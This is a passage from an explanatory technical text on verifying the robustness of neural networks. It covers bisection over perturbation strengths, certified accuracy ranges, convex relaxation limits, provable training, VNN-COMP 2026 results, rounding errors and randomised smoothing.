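| 0.117 to just below 0.175 | undecided | undecided | no failure exists |
| 0.175 or more | undecided | undecided | can find a failure |

Splitting on the sign of a + b − 1 proves robustness at every strength between 0.117 and 0.175. An engineer without this split would spend the remaining testing time on that range.

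*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) brackets the smallest change that causes a failure in this way, using PGD for the upper bound and linear programming for the lower bound. For a fast method, the researchers found the limit to within 0.00001. Their most precise method was so slow that they accepted a tolerance of 5% of the fast method's limit and tested only ten images from each of two datasets.

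Bisection works because the regions are nested. The region for tilts up to 10 degrees contains the region for tilts up to 5 degrees, so a proof for the larger region covers the smaller one, and a failure in the smaller region is also a failure in the larger one. With individual severity steps, however, a pass at the strongest step doesn't imply a pass at the others, because a network can misread a sign tilted by 4 degrees and read it correctly at 8.

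The starting range also limits the result. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches between 0 and 0.01 and returns the largest strength it has proved. If a network were robust to changes of 0.05, this search would still return a value just below 0.01. A program should therefore first try to prove robustness at the upper end of the range, and raise that end if the proof succeeds.

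Strengths close to an exact limit are also useful for testing the verifier. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) set the strength to 0.999 times the exact limit, and several verifiers reported failures that could not exist. For the two-pixel network, a correct verifier never reports a failure at 0.174 or a proof at 0.176.

### Reusing answers in the runway study

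Nested regions can also save work when two perturbations vary together. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype network from Airbus. It classifies 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, taken from a taxiing aircraft, as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and correctly classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%).

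The researchers used Marabou, a verifier that solves systems of constraints and so isn't purely an abstract-interpretation tool, but their method of reusing answers would work with any sound verifier. For each correctly classified image, they considered a grid of 30 combinations of five noise limits from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness limits from 0 to 0.5. Noise can change each pixel independently, while brightness adds the same amount to all of them.

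If the verifier proves the network robust to noise up to 0.1 combined with brightness changes up to 0.3, the proof also covers every combination in which neither limit is higher. If it finds a failure there instead, every combination in which neither limit is lower also fails. The boundary between proved and failed combinations therefore forms a staircase through the grid, and the program needs to test only the combinations along it. Elboher and colleagues called the verifier 13,231 times and deduced the other 59% of the answers. For changes in image contrast, they used bisection over nine limits, which took about 3.4 calls per image instead of nine, or 3,915 calls in total (62% fewer).

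Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. The difference between noise and brightness follows partly from the definitions, because a noise region of 0.1 includes every brightness shift of up to 0.1. A network therefore can't be more robust to noise than to brightness at the same limit. The failing noise patterns may be ones that a camera would almost never produce, so the result is weak evidence about real sensor noise.

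Even with reused answers, the hardest cases were still slow to analyze. Each call could take up to 6.25 hours, and each image up to 80 hours in total. The noise and brightness percentages cover only the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time, leaving out 48 correctly classified images. Those 48 may well be less robust than the rest, so counting them as undecided would be clearer.

### Working on the undecided cases

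Undecided cases tend to cluster between the perturbation strengths at which robustness is easy to prove and those at which failures are easy to find. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) first tested 20 strengths between 0.001 and 0.4, in steps of 0.02. It then moved inwards from the highest proved strength and the lowest failing one, in steps of 0.002, until the verifier reached its one-hour limit. Many of the timeouts occurred between the proved and failing strengths.

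A program can also search for strengths that require splitting. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), which introduced the tool Oliva, did this to build a set of hard problems. For each image, the researchers started at 8/255, halfway between 0 and 16/255. They raised the strength if an ordinary branch-and-bound program proved the case without splitting, and lowered it if the program found a failure without splitting. They kept the first strength at which the program had to split. This produced 690 cases, and in more than half of them the program examined between 50 and 1,000 pieces.

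Engineers with many undecided cases can use sampling to decide which to search first. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, generated random versions of each image, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels. They called an image weak if the network misclassified more than a quarter of its versions. The weaker an image was, the more the network's labels for its versions tended to differ. Mixed labels are therefore a useful warning sign that engineers can check without knowing the correct label, but this check misses images whose versions all get the same wrong label.

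The splitting can also be faster. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that branch and bound usually fixes the sign of one ReLU at a time and recomputes the bounds after each split. If a piece needs 16 splits before its bound becomes positive, the first 15 rounds of bounds prove nothing. The verdict boundary is the number of splits at which the bounds first prove a piece. It is a depth in the branch-and-bound tree, not a perturbation strength.

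The tool BMiner estimates this depth and skips most of the steps before it. Suppose the lower bound on the margin is −0.8 at the start and −0.6 after four splits. At that rate, 0.05 per split, it would reach zero after 16 splits in total. BMiner tries 16 splits at once and then corrects the estimate. A successful proof covers only one combination of 16 signs. BMiner must still check 16 other pieces: one where the first sign differs, one where the first sign is the same but the second differs, and so on. Together with the proved piece, these cover every possible input, so the method remains sound.

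On five networks, this reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with αβ-CROWN. The largest reduction was 44.7%, but some problems took up to 16.7% longer because the estimate overshot. BMiner solved 385 of 500 problems within the 1,000-second limit, compared with 371 for αβ-CROWN. The main benefit is therefore speed, and many cases remain undecided.

### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

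The true robust accuracy at a given strength is the share of base inputs for which the network is both correct and locally robust. It is at least the certified accuracy, which counts only proved cases, and at most the accuracy under attack, which counts every case in which the search found no failure. The gap between these two bounds is the share of undecided cases.

Take an invented set of 100 base inputs with one perturbation:

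| Result | First pass | After more splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 8 | 8 |
| Failed | 19 | 21 |
| Undecided | 12 | 3 |
| Proved | 61 | 68 |
| Certified accuracy | 61% | 68% |
| Accuracy under attack | 73% | 71% |

More splitting settles nine of the undecided cases, seven as proved and two as failed. This narrows the range for the true robust accuracy from 61–73% to 68–71%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also aims to narrow this range by improving the verification of each input.

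The range also shows when it is too early to rank two networks. If a second network has a certified accuracy of 64% and an accuracy under attack of 69%, we can't tell from the first pass which network is more robust, even though the second has the higher certified accuracy. After more splitting, the first network is probably more robust, but the ranges still overlap between 68% and 69%.

These ranges apply only to the 100 base inputs tested. If the engineers drew those inputs at random from a larger population where the true share is 70%, the share in the sample could easily be 9 points higher or lower. That uncertainty would remain even if no cases were undecided.

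Certified accuracy at a single strength can also miss large differences between networks. Two networks might both have a certified accuracy of 60% at 0.02, even though most of one network's proved limits are just above 0.02 and most of the other's are near 0.1. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore record a critical strength for every input and study how these strengths are distributed. In most cases, adversarial training significantly improved the distribution for both training and test images. Most distributions for adversarially trained networks did not follow a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an evaluator should plot the whole distribution rather than assume a standard shape. Complete verification required a lot of computation for some of the CIFAR and traffic-sign networks, which limited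 the precision of their critical strengths.

### Proving whole regions of failures

Many failing inputs have failing neighbours, and storing all of them separately would be wasteful. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov and colleagues instead prove that every input in a region makes the network fail. Their tool, PARADE, finds such a region in three steps:

1. Run a search many times to collect adversarial examples that receive the same wrong label, and fit a box around them.
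2. Use DeepPoly to compute a linear lower bound on the wrong class's lead over all other classes. If the bound is positive throughout the box, every input in the box is adversarial.
3. Otherwise, remove the parts of the box where the bound is most negative, keep the remaining sides as long as possible in total, and return to step 2.

The bounds get tighter as the box shrinks, so PARADE usually ends up with a larger proved region if it cuts the box gradually than if it cuts straight to the part where the current bound is positive.

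At a limit of 0.18, the two-pixel network has a region like this: the box with a from 0.58 to 0.78 and b from 0.576 to 0.58. Both ReLUs have inputs of at least zero throughout the box, so the margin is exactly 1.15 − 2b, which is at most −0.002. The box covers about 77% of all the failing inputs in the square, and one line in the test records can describe it.

For changes to individual pixels, PARADE found a region with more than 1,000 adversarial images in 193 of 194 attempts. A simpler method, which shrinks every side of the region by the same amount, succeeded in 141. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median region contained about 10^573 images.

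The search limit for that network was 0.008, or about two brightness levels. If each of the 3,072 colour values can take five levels, the full input region contains about 10^2147 images. The 10^573 failures that one test case represents are a vanishingly small share of these, so the count doesn't show that failures are common or how likely a camera is to produce one.

PARADE also works on ranges of geometric parameters, such as rotation, scaling and shearing, using DeepG for the proofs. It succeeded in 356 of 392 attempts. A method that split the starting box more finely but did not shrink it succeeded in 33, although it usually had at least as much time.

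Sampling can't replace these proofs. Dimitrov and colleagues also built 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5% of randomly sampled inputs were adversarial. They then sampled a small part of each region, in the corner closest to the unperturbed image. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the sampled inputs were adversarial, including nine corners where none were. An engineer relying on the average would have thought that the network failed at smaller changes than it did.

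A proved region also makes it easier to choose which image to store. An image near the region's centre can change slightly and still cause a failure, whereas one at the edge may stop failing after rounding. The researchers consider scale the main obstacle to practical use, because the proof methods cannot yet handle networks for datasets such as ImageNet.

### What remains valid after retraining

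Each proof applies to only one set of weights. Suppose retraining lowers the constant in the two-pixel network's margin from 0.15 to 0.10 and changes nothing else. The exact limit then falls from 0.175 to 0.15. A proof for changes of up to 0.16 was correct for the old network, but the new network fails for some changes in that range. Engineers can't detect this from the old proof, so they have to run the verifier again whenever they retrain the network or round its weights to fit a smaller chip.

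Proved regions of failures likewise don't carry over to a new version of the network, but the stored perturbed images can still be used to test it. Testing the new version on 30,000 stored images takes 30,000 ordinary runs of the network, while new proofs could take hours for each image.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* reviews incremental verification, which uses the branch-and-bound tree from an old network's proof to guide which pieces the program should split when verifying a new network. This works for networks with the same structure and similar weights. The program still has to compute new bounds, because the old proof's conclusion doesn't carry over to the new network.

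### Whether choosing cases on one network biases comparisons

The two-pixel example can test this. The second two-pixel network, which fails when a gets darker, has the same exact limit as the first, 0.175, and the same share of failing inputs at 0.18. Suppose an engineer fills a test set with the first network's failures at 0.18. The first network then scores 0%. For all of these inputs, a + b is greater than 1, so the second network's negative term is zero and its margin is at least 0.15. The second network therefore scores 100%, although the two networks are equally robust. A test set made from the second network's failures would reverse the scores.

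Real networks share some of their failures, so the bias is usually smaller. Suppose networks A and B each fail on 20 of 100 cases and have 10 failures in common. Both score 80% on the full set. On the 20 cases chosen because A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If B is a retrained version of A, its developers might report a large improvement even though the overall failure rate hasn't changed.

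Combining the failures of both networks gives 30 cases, and each network scores 33% on them. This set is fair to A and B, but it probably favours a third network that was not used to select the cases. Goodfellow and colleagues' results on transferred adversarial examples suggest that this effect can be large.

The choice of problems may also affect comparisons of verifiers. Oliva's greedy version solved 539 of the 690 cases in its own evaluation, while αβ-CROWN solved 307. On Ren and colleagues' 500 problems, which used networks with the same names, αβ-CROWN solved 371 and Oliva solved 328. The choice of problems is only one possible reason for the reversal, because the two evaluations also used different computers and possibly different settings.

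Engineers can avoid most of this bias by keeping two test sets. They choose the cases and strengths in the main set from the specification, before running any network, and use this set to compare networks. The second set contains known failures, which they use to check whether old faults have returned. To compare worst cases, they should run the same search and proof methods on each network, with the same time limits, and report both ends of each range.

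## When the bounds are too loose, too slow or wrong

A case can stay undecided because the bounds are too loose to prove a true property, or because the verifier runs out of time or memory. The verifier can also be wrong and report a proof for a region that contains a failing input.

### How looseness builds up

Intervals can lose precision even where every ReLU passes its input on unchanged. Take a layer that rotates the point (x, y) by 45 degrees, giving the new values 0.707x − 0.707y and 0.707x + 0.707y. If x and y can each vary by ±0.01, the interval for each new value is ±0.014. Each further rotation layer widens the interval by another 41%, because intervals don't capture the dependence between the two values. After ten layers the interval is ±0.32, although each value can only vary by ±0.01, since ten rotations of 45 degrees are equivalent to a quarter turn.

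Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact for affine layers but lose precision at unstable ReLUs, whose input range includes both negative and positive values. For a range from −r to r, the DeepZ rule adds a noise term of r/4. Suppose 100 unstable ReLUs, each with a range of ±0.1, feed one neuron through weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Their noise terms of 0.025 each together widen the neuron's range by 100 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.25 in each direction. A wider range is more likely to include zero, so more ReLUs in the next layer become unstable and add their own errors.

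Larger input regions also make more ReLUs unstable. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021), which bounds how fast a network's output can change, found that choosing zonotopes over intervals for the forward pass mattered less as the region grew. It conjectures that the two domains perform about equally well when so many ReLUs are unstable.

### The barrier for single-neuron methods

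For the two-pixel network, linear bounds with the best slopes proved robustness up to 0.125, but the exact limit is 0.175. No method that approximates each ReLU separately with a convex shape can prove robustness beyond 0.125. The tightest such shape is a triangle, bounded below by the lines 0 and x and above by the line that joins the ends of the ReLU graph.

At a limit of 0.125, the point a = b = 0.525 gives an output of 0 from the first ReLU and an input of 0.05 to the second, so the true margin is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The triangle for the second ReLU allows outputs up to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.15, which reduces the margin to zero. Even a perfect optimiser would find this point and could not rule it out.

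Salman and colleagues measured the same barrier on real networks in 2019, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 processor-years to compute exact optima over such triangles. These optima closed little of the gap between the perturbation strengths that fast methods could prove safe and those at which PGD found failures.

Splitting gets past this barrier, and conditions that link several neurons can too. α,β-CROWN uses both, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its linking conditions, called cutting planes, exclude combinations of neuron values that the separate triangles allow.

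For a given classifier there is, in principle, another network that behaves almost identically and that intervals can verify, but Albarghouthi warns that constructing it is likely to take exponential effort. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that intervals cannot prove.

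### Training a network to be provable

Instead of improving the proof method, developers can train a network whose bounds are tight. Interval-bound training, often called IBP training, does the following for each training image:

1. Compute an interval for every class score over the whole input region.
2. Combine the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others.
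3. Compute the usual loss on these worst-case scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Interval calculations are cheap enough for developers to repeat them over millions of training steps.

The two-pixel network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Halving the weight of the second ReLU gives the margin 0.15 + ReLU(a − b) − 0.5 ReLU(a + b − 1) and raises the limit provable with intervals from 0.0875 to 0.15. But the network relies on the second ReLU to recognise the other class. For an image of that class with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, halving the weight changes the margin from −0.05, which gives the correct class, to +0.05, which gives the wrong one.

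Later methods combine this loss with a less strict one. MTL-IBP (De Palma et al., 2024) averages the interval loss with the loss on an adversarial example found by search, using a weight that sets the balance between provability and accuracy. Developers then verify the trained network with a method that gives tighter bounds than intervals do.

Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

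| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
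| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The network with standard training on RobustBench gets 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. Networks trained for provable robustness are about 9 to 11 points less accurate on these images at 2/255 and 37 points less accurate at 8/255, though some of the difference may come from the networks' designs. Training for provable robustness seems to lower accuracy more than training against known attacks does. The top RobustBench network gets 93.7% of unaltered images right and 73.7% under attack at 8/255, but the second figure is only an upper bound on its true robustness.

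At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may be more robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3%, if all its undecided images are counted as not robust, and 74.6%, if they are all counted as robust. The same range for the standard network is 66.0% to 72.6%. The 2,994 undecided images across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

These limits are also small compared with the changes a camera introduces. Covering 99% of noisy sign images would take a limit of about 49 brightness levels. Even at a limit of 8 levels, these networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

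### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, a newcomer called Vibecheck solved 92%, and PyRAT solved 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

The overall shares depend heavily on one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplied almost a third of the problems. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

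| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Failures found by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 1,047 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 110 |
| MTL-IBP networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
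| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 70 |

These shares don't estimate how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary photograph, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose which problems to include. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain linear bounds could verify. For the MTL-IBP networks, Kaulen deliberately included images on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems, but the networks in them are unusual. They restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and instead of ReLU they use a function that jumps between those two values. The result is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary ReLU network trained on the same signs.

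The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the problems, while the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. ACT's score is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because the benchmark excluded every image for which a long PGD search found a failure. A program that answered "proved" every time could therefore get full marks unless another tool found a failure that PGD had missed. On a different benchmark, where eight of the 72 problems had known counterexamples, ACT found one and received penalties on the other seven.

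### Faster analysis of larger networks

Better bounds take more computation as networks grow. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) compare the domains on networks that apply the same layer repeatedly in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. If the layer has p values and runs L times, the computation grows in proportion to Lp² for intervals and L²p³ for zonotopes, so doubling L doubles the computation for intervals but quadruples it for zonotopes. Their own domain keeps the number of noise terms constant.

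Other researchers speed up an existing analysis without changing its bounds. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scepter, which takes advantage of the fact that much of the work depends only on a network's architecture. For example, in two successive one-dimensional convolutions with three weights each, every output depends on five neighbouring inputs, whatever the weights are. A general tool works out such patterns during every analysis, and the graphics processor often waits while the main processor does this. Scepter works them out once and generates a program for that architecture. Engineers can reuse the program for new images and after retraining, but they must still compute new bounds.

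Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing linear bounds, on networks that both could handle. It also completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.9 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000 neurons. Albarghouthi put the largest networks analysed by such methods in 2021 at up to a million neurons.

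α,β-CROWN failed on both large networks in Singh and colleagues' tests, running out of memory on one and time on the other. Yet it solved all 18 VGG-16 problems in the competition, some of which changed only a single pixel. Whether a network is "too large" thus depends on the perturbation and the settings as well as on the number of neurons.

An analysis can finish and still return bounds too loose to prove robustness. In exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general DeepPoly program, so they are just as loose. For the two-pixel network at a limit of 0.15, DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is −0.10, which is too low to prove robustness, and a faster computer would not change it. A useful claim about VGG-16 has to state the perturbation, its strength and the share of images proved robust.

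Speed produces more proofs when a program can use it to split a problem into more pieces. One competition benchmark has 80 stability properties of a drone controller with six inputs. With the same splitting procedure, Scepter solved all 80 within 19 seconds each, and auto_LiRPA solved 12 within 25 seconds. Scepter examined a median of 6.3 million pieces per second. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also solved all 80 in the competition. Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA was much smaller on a set of safety properties for control systems, where it solved 33 of 36 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

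### What this means for language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying such properties is NP-hard. Every known method of deciding them therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, so verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete and leave some cases undecided.

Language models share this problem, and the bounds on their attention are also loose. The smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about single attention heads in the first two of its twelve layers. These statements don't establish that the model's answer stays the same when a question contains a typing error. One kind of zonotope would need about 590,000 terms for each attention score, so the paper's program computes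 bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about a second per sample. Linear bounds were tighter than intervals on small models but looser on GPT-2.

A proof of local robustness for a whole current language model therefore seems far off, and evaluators have to rely mainly on perturbed test sets. They can still verify small components, such as the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, which detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language network turns each sentence into numbers, and the classifier takes 30 of them as input. The input region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its reworded versions.

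A proof covers the classifier's answer for every point in the box, but not for a rewording whose numbers fall outside it. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a failing point, which α,β-CROWN found in 61% of the boxes, need not correspond to any real sentence.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and above 16,777,216 it can't represent odd whole numbers. Suppose a network computes its margin as (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5, for x between 0.6 and 1. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, and the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in this range. The computed margin is then −0.5, so the network misclassifies every input the proof covers.

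The result also depends on the order of operations. If the software subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is correct. The same network can therefore give different answers on different hardware.

This example is artificial, but the problem also affects real verification tools. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs to a trained network that contradicted robustness claims from a complete verifier. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

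The remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the first sum then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the result is undecided, which is safe. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The bounds must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which may add numbers in a different order.

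Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside that region. In 2026 the input had to lie within the region exactly. If the network's output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

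An engineer can reduce the risk by treating a case as proved only if its lower bound exceeds a small safety margin, such as ten times the largest difference between 32-bit and 64-bit scores on the test images. This is still not a proof, since an untested image could have a rounding error larger than the margin.

### Planted failures

Bugs in a verifier can also produce false proofs. They are hard to notice because, if no tool can find a failing input, nobody knows whether a reported proof is right. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks that contain planted counterexamples, which gradient searches such as PGD are unlikely to find. If a verifier reports a proof for a region that contains one, the proof is wrong.

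The 2026 edition had 60 problems. PyRAT proved 14, found failures in 7 and left 39 undecided, with no wrong answers. Vibecheck also proved 14 and found failures in 39. α,β-CROWN found failures in 45 but received one penalty. Its team designed the benchmark, which may have helped it. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on problems with confirmed counterexamples.

A tool receives a penalty for a false proof or for reporting a failure without a valid counterexample. One tool, Agate, received 955 penalties in the main track, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them. An engineer choosing a verifier should find out which kind of error it made, because an invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the network, while a false proof could end up in a safety case.

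Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. That is encouraging, but a clean record on known problems can't show that a program is free of bugs. Engineers can also run sampled inputs through the network and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds, as ACT does. A single value outside its bounds reveals an error even if the final answer is correct.

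### Verifying the verifier

Tests can miss a rule that is wrong only for rare values. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProveSound, which checks the mathematical rules themselves. A developer writes each rule, called an abstract transformer, in a specialised language, ConstraintFlow. ProveSound then builds a symbolic network, which represents any part of any network the rule could apply to. It passes the soundness condition to a solver, a program that determines whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas.

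To check DeepPoly's upper line, the solver searches for numbers l < 0 < u and an x between l and u for which ReLU(x) is greater than u(x − l)/(u − l). None exist, so the rule is sound. If the developer had typed x + l instead of x − l, the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and x = 0, where the faulty line gives −0.5 but ReLU(x) is 0. The symbolic network isn't tied to one architecture, so a successful check covers networks with any number of layers.

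ProveSound checks the specification, not the code of existing libraries such as auto_LiRPA, whose complex code is hard to verify directly. Scepter narrows the gap between specification and code because it starts from ConstraintFlow specifications and comes with a proof that specialising the program preserves the bounds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors are still possible, as are bugs in the code generator.

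In the long term, the competition's organisers instead want to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input and takes the network's most common prediction. It only requires running the network, so it works for networks that are too large or complicated for the methods above.

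Moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much of the vote can change. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, it stays the winner for every change with a Euclidean length below:

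R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 10,000 noisy copies of a sign "50". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9993, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.2 and R is 0.80. If only 9,500 copies get that label, R falls to about 0.4. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "50", R would rise to only 0.95.

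The Euclidean limit shrinks when the evaluator converts it into a limit per pixel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once, R = 0.80 allows each value to change by about 3.7 brightness levels. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same R allows about half a level.

The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, so the product has to use voting too. A car that used 1,000 noisy copies of each sign image would have to run the network 1,000 times for each decision. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, so developers also have to train the network on very noisy images, which usually lowers its accuracy on clear ones.

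A sound proof by abstract interpretation guarantees that no input in the region fails, provided that the program and its arithmetic are correct. A smoothing certificate relies on random sampling, so it can be wrong by chance. If an evaluator certifies 1,000 images at 99.9% confidence each, up to one certificate will be false on average, and the evaluator cannot tell from the certificates which are false.
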